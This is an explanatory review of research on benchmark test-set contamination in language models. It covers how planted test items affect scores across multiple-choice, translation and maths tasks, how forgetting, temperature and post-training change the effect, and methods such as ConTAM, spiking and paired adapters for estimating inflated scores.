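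Forgetting explains the fall. In another run, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of the 124M model's training. After about 12 billion further tokens of new text, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. But when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model never completely lost its advantage in predicting the planted questions.

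They also compared four benchmarks within one larger model, a partly trained OLMo 7B. They inserted four copies of every benchmark question into its training data and continued training. Accuracy immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, the gain on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was no longer statistically significant, but about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PiQA. HellaSwag and PiQA tend to have longer answer options, which may give the model more text to remember, but a comparison of only four benchmarks that differ in many ways can't establish that length is the reason.

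Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to a fraction

w = (1 − γ_{t₁+1}λ) · (1 − γ_{t₁+2}λ) · … · (1 − γ_{t₂}λ).

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, an update loses half its direct contribution in about 23,000 steps. Forgetting in the 124M model was always faster than this rate. Bordt and colleagues infer that by the end of training, OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because an early update also affects every later one, and because they had to assume Llama's weight decay.

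*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Four copies of the test data added about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19. In the 1.6B model above, which trained on far less text per parameter, four copies added 16 points and 144 added 43.

### Translation

A translation is usually longer than a label, and the model has to write it out. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of text in several languages. They planted the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition, after removing items that already occurred in the training data. To save computation, they trained each contaminated model from a saved checkpoint of the clean model, replacing some of the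 ordinary text with 1, 10 or 100 copies of the test data.

They leaked the source sentences alone, the reference translations alone, or both together in the test's format. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short runs of words it shares with the reference. The table gives the average change in BLEU over 13 language pairs, calculated from the published scores, for copies planted after 90% of training.

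| Leaked text | Replicas | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 100 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Translation only | 100 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Both | 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Both | 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 |
| Both | 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 |

Even 100 copies of the source sentences alone had almost no effect, which supports the narrower definition of contamination, under which the training data must include the answer. The translations alone also had little effect, perhaps because the model could not learn which source sentence each one belonged to. Planting both together produced large gains. With 100 copies, the 8B model's English-to-Czech score rose from 22.7 to 44.9.

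Some of the gain comes from training on good translations, which any test set contains. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the 2024 test set, which they had not planted in the pretraining data. The next table shows the 8B model's gains averaged over four language pairs (English to German, English to Russian, English to Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian).

| Replicas of the 2023 test | Gain on 2023 test | Gain on 2024 test |
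|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 2.7 |

With one copy of the test data in pretraining, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared on the clean test and can be attributed to practice at the task, which leaves a contamination effect of less than 1 BLEU point. With 100 copies, practice accounts for only about a sixth of the gain. The comparison is rough because a BLEU point does not mean the same thing on different tests, and Kocyigit and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition.

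The timing of the leak also changed the result. Adding 100 replicas 30% of the way through the 8B model's training raised its German-to-English score to about 70, but the score fell to about 40 by the end. Adding them at 90% gave a final score of 47.6, against 33.6 for the clean model. Replicas scattered through training tended to have the largest final effect, and Bordt and colleagues also found that spacing out the copies helped a model retain them. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, also describes a substantial effect from adding whole test sets late in training, but calls such intensive leakage unlikely in practice.

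In BERT, unlike in the translation models, Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation, up to 17 points, when the items came early, and none when they came late. The learning rate fell steadily during training, so late items changed the model less. When the learning rate stayed constant, late items did have some effect. The translation models' learning rate also fell, but they were tested without the further training on the task that BERT received.

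Contamination also did not help in languages that Kocyigit and colleagues had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. They planted 100 replicas of test items in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, and the 8B model still scored less than 2 BLEU on all three.

### Full solutions to mathematics problems

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied the longest answers, using the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the competition-style benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. The reference solutions run from 15 to 1,949 tokens. A program marks an attempt correct if its final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

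They trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. They shuffled between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training data, replacing some of the web text to keep the total amount of data the same.

A replica has about 1.4 million tokens. For the 344M model, one replica is 0.02% of the training data, 100 replicas are 2% and 3,162 are 64%. For the 34M model, which trained on a tenth as much text, 100 replicas are about a fifth. The same number of replicas is therefore a much larger share of a small model's training data, but the larger models still benefited more.

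With up to 10 replicas, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At around 100 replicas they jumped, and heavily contaminated models solved nearly all the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues then made two altered versions of the test, one with the problems reworded but the numbers kept, and one with only the numbers and answers changed. The gain disappeared in both, and no reported score was above 0.04%.

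These models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere. But they were too small to solve competition problems however they were worded, so the results do not show how exposure would affect a stronger model. Larger models can connect different wordings of the same question. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13B Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on rephrased versions of the benchmark's questions.

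### What a single replica changes

A score near the baseline does not mean that the model learned nothing from the replicas. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Lower is better. For each number of replicas, R, they fitted a curve to the losses of the differently sized models:

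L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

C is the training computation, about 6 × parameters × tokens. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero at a rate set by α(R), and C₀(R) sets the term's size. E(R) is the lowest loss that more computation could reach if the curve continued indefinitely.

For clean data, the fitted E(0) is 3.594, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.7% per token (e^(−3.594) ≈ 0.027). With 316 replicas, E falls to 0.0347, and the probability rises to about 97% per token.

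Almost every model that saw even one replica had a loss below 3.594. If the curve for clean data holds at any scale, no amount of computation would let a clean model match them. Schaeffer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the result depends on it entirely. They fitted three parameters to only five models, and the largest used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, so their estimate of E(0) could be far off. A much larger model trained on the same text would very probably assign the correct tokens of a mathematical solution an average probability above 2.7%, which would break the supposed limit.

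The contrast between loss and score is the more secure finding. One replica made the solutions much more probable, but the models still did not write them out after ten. Exposure therefore changed the models well before it affected the benchmark score.

### Why length matters

In a long memorised solution, a small risk of error at each token adds up. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in most of their models, the loss at the t-th token is roughly

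L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α).

E and α here are different from the E and α in the scaling law. The loss usually falls as the solution goes on, because the model has more text from which to identify the solution it is reproducing. A sets how large the loss is at the start, α sets how quickly it falls, and E is the level it never falls below.

If everything so far is correct, the model writes the next correct token with probability e^(−L_t). The probability of a whole solution of T tokens is the product of these probabilities, which is e raised to minus the sum of the losses. Replacing the sum with an integral from 1 to T gives

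P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) · (T^(1−α) − 1)).

Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, with E = 0 and A = 0.5. If α = 0.5, then T^(1−α) is 10, the exponent is −(0.5/0.5) · (10 − 1) = −9, and P is about 0.0001. If α = 1.5, then T^(1−α) is 0.1, the exponent is −(0.5/−0.5) · (0.1 − 1) = −0.9, and P is about 0.41. Adding up the losses instead of integrating gives about 0.0001 and 0.30, so the integral is a loose approximation, but P is still much higher when α = 1.5. The table extends the example to other lengths.

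| Solution length | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.38 |

When α is above 1, the losses shrink fast enough that their sum stays below a fixed limit, and P levels off, here at e^(−1), or 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "deterministic lock-in". When α is 1 or less, the sum keeps growing, so the model can reproduce short solutions but eventually fails on long ones ("brittle memorization"). If E is clearly above zero, P falls exponentially with length whatever α is. For instance, if E is 0.05, the probability of a correct token never exceeds about 95%, and over 100 tokens this alone multiplies P by 0.007.

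The formula does not fit every model. In the 344M model with 3,162 replicas, the average loss rises again at late positions, because only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach token 800 and these long solutions are harder to memorise. The formula also gives only the probability of copying the reference solution exactly, although a different solution with the same answer would count as correct.

### Sampling temperature

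The formula applies to sampling at temperature 1, where the model draws each token according to its own probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always writes the most likely token. A heavily contaminated model then only needs to rank the correct token first at each step, and length made almost no difference to its score.

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to sample unlikely tokens. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. From temperature 0 to 1, they fell by a factor of about 2 for models with up to 10 replicas and up to 40 for the most contaminated models. The drop was larger for longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 replicas, accuracy dropped by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of around 400.

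Schaeffer and colleagues account for this by replacing α with α/τ, where τ is the temperature. If a wrong token is r times as likely as the correct one at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/τ) times as likely at temperature τ. A small r is approximately equal to the loss, so a loss of A · t^(−α) becomes roughly A^(1/τ) · t^(−α/τ). A model with α = 0.8 therefore has an effective α of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5, which is enough for long solutions, but only 0.8 at a temperature of 1.

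They describe high temperature as a "truth serum" and suggest that testers could use it to detect contamination. The method distinguishes memorisation from ability well in models with no mathematical ability. In a stronger model, random tokens would also disrupt solutions that the model works out rather than recalls, especially long ones, so a falling score would not by itself indicate memorisation.

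### Fresh data and fine-tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times as much data, all of it new, while keeping the number of replicas fixed. This lowered the loss on the test solutions in clean models but raised it in contaminated ones, because the replicas became a smaller share of the data. The result agrees with those from the Hubble models, a suite built to study memorisation. Extra data began to raise the loss at 32 replicas for the 34M model and at one replica for the 93M model.

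The effect of fine-tuning on the MATH train split also depended on the number of replicas. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions in models with fewer than 10 replicas, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. In 14 of 17 conditions, the contaminated models became better at predicting solutions to problems with changed numbers, so they did learn from fine-tuning. But they also forgot some of what they had memorised, and in heavily contaminated models this outweighed what they learned. A benchmark score may therefore drop after fine-tuning because the model has forgotten some of the test data, even if it has not become worse at the task.

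### Leaked data after post-training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether a contamination effect that has faded during pretraining can return. They continued pretraining four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They trained two versions of each model and included the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the data for only one. That version was trained on five copies of them, in the same format as the test, within the first 2 billion tokens.

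Accuracy rose sharply when the model was exposed to the test data, and it rose more on MBPP than on GSM8K. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same, so an audit then would have found almost no effect on scores.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the train splits, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy worked solutions, or GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The contaminated versions pulled ahead again, by more than 2 points in every reported case but one and by about 4 at most. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the larger gap.

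Individually, these gaps are barely distinguishable from chance. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate 95% margins from the number of test items and treat the two scores as independent. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a margin of nearly 4 points for mid-range scores, and MBPP has 500, which gives about 6. Comparing the two versions problem by problem would probably narrow these margins, but the margins also leave out variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once. The main evidence is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

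To see whether the contaminated models had really become better at the task, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on the other two. The difference between their advantages on GSM8K and GSMPlus grew with model size for the supervised fine-tuned models and shrank with model size for the GRPO-trained ones.

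They conclude that GRPO can turn leaked data into more general skill. GSMPlus is a poor test of this, because a model that has memorised a GSM8K problem may be more likely to solve an edited version of it. HumanEval avoids this difficulty, but it has only 164 problems, so its margin of error by the same calculation is about 10 points.

The return of the effect may be consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can erase memorised solutions. They saw this only with more than 10 replicas, and Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared a model's loss before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the accuracy of two models after the same post-training. Fine-tuning could weaken a model's memory of the exact text and still make what it remembers more useful for answering.

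### How much depends on the task

Within a single task, a larger model, more copies of the test data, or later exposure to it can each change the effect on scores severalfold. Results for different tasks are therefore comparable only if these conditions are similar. One pair of models comes close, but in most of the experiments the conditions differ. For example, the 8B translation model has over 20 times as many parameters as the largest MATH model.

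| | Bordt and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose an option | Write a full solution |
| Parameters | 350M | 344M |
| Training tokens | About 7 billion | About 7 billion |
| Main training text | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-Edu, deduplicated |
| Position of test items | Random | Random |
| Score without exposure | 44.7% | Close to zero |
| Score with about 10 copies | 69.9% (12 copies) | Close to zero (10 copies) |

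The two experiments are nearly the same in size, amount of data, repetition and timing, but a dozen copies added 25 points on the multiple-choice questions, while ten added almost nothing on MATH. Weight decay does not explain the difference, because Schaeffer and colleagues set it to zero, which should have made their model forget more slowly. The most likely cause is the task. A modest rise in the probability of the right option can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. On MATH, a single copy already produced a large change in probability, but to write out a solution the model has to avoid mistakes for hundreds of tokens.

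The tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring. Most of the multiple-choice questions test common sense or general knowledge, and a small model can already answer some of them, but it cannot solve competition mathematics. BLEU and ROUGE-L give partial credit for a partly remembered text, so the score can rise gradually with each replica. A mathematical solution that goes wrong halfway usually scores zero, which may be one reason why MATH scores stay flat and then jump.

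Some experiments compare datasets within the same model, with the same number of copies planted at the same time. OLMo 7B kept more of its gain on HellaSwag and PiQA than on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, and the small Qwen model's gain at the time of exposure was larger on MBPP than on GSM8K. These differences cannot come from model size, repetition or timing. But the datasets also differ in subject, difficulty, length and wording, so the cause remains unclear. A better experiment would plant one set of problems in one model, then test it on those problems with answer options, with a request for the final answer only, and with a request for the full solution.

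## How much of a released model's score is due to contamination

Suppose a test correctly shows that a model trained on 30% of a benchmark's items. This does not reveal how much its score rose, because the model might have solved many of those items anyway. If exposure to one item doesn't affect the answers to others, then

score effect = r · (a₁ − a₀).

Contamination raises a model's score by r(a₁ − a₀), where r is the share of items that leaked, a₁ is the model's accuracy on those items, and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on them without exposure. If 30% of the items leaked and the model gets all of them right, the effect is 3 points when a₀ is 90% and 24 points when a₀ is 20%.

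A detector can help to estimate r, and an ordinary evaluation then gives a₁. Estimating a₀ is harder because it describes a model that nobody has trained. The Anti-Hack score in effect sets a₀ to zero, which gives only a lower bound on the uncontaminated score. Researchers estimate a₀ using either the items that did not leak or a second model that never saw the leaked items.

### Comparing all items with clean ones

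Developers who can search the training data can most easily estimate the effect by removing the test items that overlap with it and seeing how far the score falls. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The search flagged 29% of PIQA, and GPT-3's score fell 3 points without those items, so OpenAI marked the result with an asterisk. Another task, in which the model removes symbols inserted into a word, had high overlap but no drop in score. The search ignored such symbols, so many matches were spurious.

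Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this drop the *estimated performance gain*. If the model's accuracy is a_f on the flagged items and a_c on the clean ones, then

estimated gain = [r · a_f + (1 − r) · a_c] − a_c = r · (a_f − a_c).

The method therefore uses accuracy on the clean items as a stand-in for a₀. On PIQA, 29% of the items were flagged and GPT-3's gain was 3 points, so it scored about 10 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones.

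The estimate depends on which benchmark items are counted as contaminated. Singh and colleagues developed the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) to decide this. Each item gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of it occurs in the training data. The scoring rule that worked best finds the longest run of at least eight tokens that the item shares with the data and divides the run's length by the item's. Counting only the longest run prevents scattered stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in an arithmetic problem, from adding up to a high score.

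ConTAM then picks the cut-off that gives the clearest gain for each model and benchmark. The measure of clarity is

z = estimated gain / (σ/√N),

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark. For example, if a model scores 60% on 1,000 items and 55% on the 500 clean ones, σ is 0.49 and z is 0.05/(0.49/√500), or 2.3.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks), and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models, which are much smaller, gained roughly 2 to 8 points. On two common-sense benchmarks, COPA and Social-I-QA, up to about half the items overlapped with the training data, but no model gained significantly.

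Larger models gained more from contamination in about half of the cases, but the larger Llama models gained less on HellaSwag, PIQA and TriviaQA. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models already did so well on the three benchmarks that contamination could add little.

### The estimates for Llama 3

Meta largely followed these recommendations when it analysed Llama 3 in 2024. It flagged an item if enough of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also occurred in the pretraining data. For each benchmark, it chose the cut-off that gave the largest significant gain across three model sizes. The table shows some of the results. The last column shows the difference between the 405B model's accuracy on flagged and clean items, calculated by dividing its gain by the share of items flagged.

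| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B | Flagged minus clean, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 17 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 15 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5 |

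The amount of overlap is a poor predictor of the gain in score. Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, had almost the same share of flagged items as PIQA, but the 405B model's estimated gain was ten times as large on PIQA. One possible reason is that the answers to Natural Questions are facts that appear in many places, so a model can learn them without seeing the test.

The PIQA and HellaSwag gains may not all come from leaked items either. Singh and colleagues scored these benchmarks by answer probability, and a phrase from the correct answer can become more probable because it occurs in unrelated training documents. They doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

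The largest estimate, a gain of 41 points on BIG-Bench Hard, is the least believable. The 405B model scored 85.9% on the full benchmark, so a gain that large means it scored only about 45% on the clean items. But these are just 5% of the benchmark, and they may come mostly from its hardest tasks, which would lower the score regardless of contamination. For HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU, the overlap was so high that Meta could not produce a usable estimate.

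### How difficulty biases the comparison

Subtracting a model's score on the clean items from its full score measures the gain from contamination only if the clean and flagged items would be equally difficult without exposure. Suppose half of a benchmark leaked, but exposure had no effect. If the leaked half consists of well-known, easy questions, the model might score 80% on it and 60% on the rest. The full score would be 70%, and the comparison would wrongly attribute 10 points to contamination.

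The estimated gain can also be too low. If the leaked half is harder, the model might have scored 40% on it without exposure and 60% with it. If it also scores 60% on the clean half, the estimated gain is zero, even though exposure raised the full score by 10 points. Meta's estimate of −3.1 points for the 8B model on WorldSense could be an example of this, or just noise.

ConTAM may add a further bias because it selects the cut-off with the clearest gain, and some cut-offs will separate easy items from hard ones by chance. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that searching through unsuitable measures could favour those that flag easy items, and that their whole analysis is correlational. The method also cannot show that leaked items had no effect, because it counts flagged items without a gain as false alarms.

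### Model pairs with planted test items

Planting test items in the training data at random removes the bias from difficulty. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair trained on the same web text, but one model's data also included planted book passages, biographies and test items. The researchers randomly assigned each test item a number of copies (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), with fewer items given the higher numbers. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

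In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions with short written answers. The models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies for the same effect. The contaminated models mostly did no better than the matching clean models on items with no copies, so practice at the task contributed little to the gains.

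Exposure sometimes lowered accuracy. Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each WinoGrande pair in the training data. The contaminated models did worse on the other sentence, which has the opposite answer, than on sentences from pairs they had not seen at all, perhaps because they repeated the memorised answer. They also did worse on planted items tested in a different format. When an item was multiple-choice in the training data but fill-in-the-blank in the test, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies increased.

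A follow-up paper, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), measures the size of the effect with the 8B pair trained on 500 billion tokens. Each test had 500 questions, 30% of them planted. The table shows the typical difference between the contaminated model's score and its clean twin's. Dividing this by 0.3 gives the approximate gain on the planted questions alone.

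| Benchmark | Score raised by, 16 copies | Score raised by, 64 or 256 copies | Gain on planted questions, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 3.0 | 4.6 | 15 |
| MMLU | 6.4 | 13.1 | 44 |
| PopQA | 11.6 | 24.0 | 80 |

Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from how many questions the clean model could already answer. It scores about 54% on MMLU, so perfect memorisation could add at most 46 points on the planted questions, and the actual gain was close to that. On PopQA, a gain of 80 points is possible only if the clean model answers fewer than about a fifth of the questions correctly. On WinoGrande, the clean model scores about 72%, so it could gain up to 28 points, but exposure added only about half of that.

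### Spiking the training data

Training an uncontaminated copy of every large model would be far too expensive. Wei, Li and colleagues propose a cheaper method called *spiking*. Before training, the developer adds some test items to the training data at known rates and keeps others out. After training, the developer can measure how the model behaves on items it has and has not seen, and use this to correct its scores on items that may or may not have been in the training data.

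The correction uses up to two predictions for each item i. The first, mᵢ, is the probability that the item was in the training data. It is calculated from how predictable the item's text is to the model, using a two-parameter curve fitted to the planted items. The second, cᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure to the item. One way to estimate it is from another model's confidence in the right answer.

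If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the *weighting* estimator is

Σ (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ).

It gives less weight to items that the model has probably seen. The *combined* estimator keeps every item but replaces suspicious results with predictions:

(1/n) Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ].

Here is an invented example with four items.

| Item | Result (y) | Probability seen (m) | Predicted without exposure (c) | Weight (1 − m) | Combined value |
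|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The ordinary score is 75%. The weighting estimate is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/2.0, or 60%. The combined estimate is 1.97/4, or 49%. It is lower than the weighting estimate because the two suspicious items also look difficult, so the model would probably have failed at least one of them. The weighting estimate depends mostly on the other two items.

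Both estimators depend on how well m separates seen from unseen items, and this varies greatly with the number of copies of an item in the training data. On three benchmarks, the measures that Wei, Li and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.52 to 0.56 for items with one copy, which is close to guessing. The AUC was 0.66 to 0.79 for 16 copies and 0.97 to 1.00 for 64 or more.

The researchers then tested the corrections on simulated MMLU tests, again with 30% of the questions planted. The table shows the typical error in points, measured against the clean twin's score. In the last three columns, all the planted questions had 64 or 256 copies, and the researchers chose questions that were easy, medium or hard for the clean twin.

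| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Cut-off with the largest gain | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

In the top row, contamination raised the score by about half a point when the questions were easy and 29 points when they were hard, although the benchmark, the share of leaked questions and the heavy repetition were the same. A perfect detector would have given the same result in both cases, so a detector's result is little help in estimating how much contamination raised the score.

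Correction can also make a score less accurate. When the leaked questions were easy, the uncorrected score was almost right, and every correction made it less accurate by at least 7 points. When they were hard, every correction reduced the error but still left a large one. A developer would not normally know whether the leaked questions were easy or hard.

The second row tests the idea behind ConTAM, but uses predictability scores instead of matches in the training data. For questions seen once, choosing the cut-off with the largest gain produced an error of 7.4 points, compared with 1.8 when the score was left unadjusted. This supports the worry that the procedure can find gains that do not exist.

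Spiking would take a developer little effort, since ten planted items were enough to calibrate the weighting estimator, although the predictions of correctness needed several hundred. The planted text does not have to come from the benchmark. After calibration on Wikipedia passages, weighting reduced the error for heavily repeated items from 13.1 to 5.5 points on MMLU and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. With 16 copies, however, it increased the error on MMLU from 6.4 to 6.9.

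The experiments cover only exact copies, so they do not show whether spiking can correct for reworded or translated ones. The simulation was also easier than real use because the results on unplanted questions came from the clean twin, which removed random differences between the two models. Above all, the developer has to plant the questions before training, so spiking cannot help with a model that has already been trained. Wei, Li and colleagues think some developers would cooperate, and cite Apertus, an open model whose developers planted text to study memorisation.

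### Paired adapters on new tasks

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can train both a contaminated model and an uncontaminated one to compare. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh who led the ConTAM work) did this with 2,048 newly written tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. A Python task might ask for a function that keeps records with a value of at least X, where X is 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has an arbitrary key, and the correct value for that key appears only in the leaked data. A program inserts the model's choice into the code and runs it on hidden test data, and only one choice passes every test.

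A model not trained on the leaked data can therefore only guess, and should be right 25% of the time, which fixes a₀ by design. For each model and language, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Adapter A was trained on the answers for half of the tasks, and adapter B on those for the other half. For each task, the score effect is the accuracy of the adapter trained on the answer minus that of the other adapter.

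The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The table shows the effect, in points, on the original tasks, on reworded versions, and on versions in which Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect, original | Effect, reworded | Effect, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
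| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All 12 effects are statistically significant. Exposure helped Mistral more on Python and Gemma more on SQL, so neither kind of task is consistently more sensitive to contamination. Singh concludes that the effect depends on the combination of model and benchmark.

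The settings may explain the reversal instead. Singh chose the strength at which to apply each adapter, using about 0.31 on SQL and 0.41 on Python for Mistral, and about 0.44 on SQL and 0.28 on Python for Gemma. In both models, the language with the stronger adapter showed the larger effect. Gemma's SQL run also used a sampling temperature of 1.8, while the other three runs used 0.7. Repeating the experiment with the same settings in every run would show how much of the reversal remains. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

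LeakScale measures exposure in fine-tuning, not pretraining. Each leaked answer appeared 64 times in a short final stage of training, where leaked examples made up between 8% and 19% of the data. The tasks are also impossible without the leaked information, whereas a capable model can solve many ordinary benchmark items without it. The effects therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a few copies in a web crawl would add to a released model's score.

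### Why some gains survive rewording

Rewording the tasks made almost no difference to the gains in LeakScale, but in the MATH experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the problems eliminated the gains from memorised solutions. No experiment has established why the results differ, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

LeakScale's rewording may leave the most useful clue unchanged. Every version of a task keeps the same key and correct value, so a model that has linked the two can ignore the rest of the text. A MATH problem has no such key, so the model has to recognise the problem from reworded text.

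The Hubble experiments fit this explanation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and of invented biographies. The models could not answer the original MMLU questions but could still supply facts about the invented people. A person's name stays the same in every paraphrase and may work like LeakScale's key.

Answer length could matter too. In LeakScale, the model chooses one of four values, so even a weak memory can raise its accuracy above 25%, whereas in MATH it has to reproduce a whole solution.

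The MATH models were also far smaller than the two pretrained models in LeakScale. This probably matters, because larger models in other experiments have gained from rephrased or translated test sets that contained no special keys. Giving each reworded LeakScale task a new key would test whether the models relied on the original key. If the gains disappeared, they must have relied on it.
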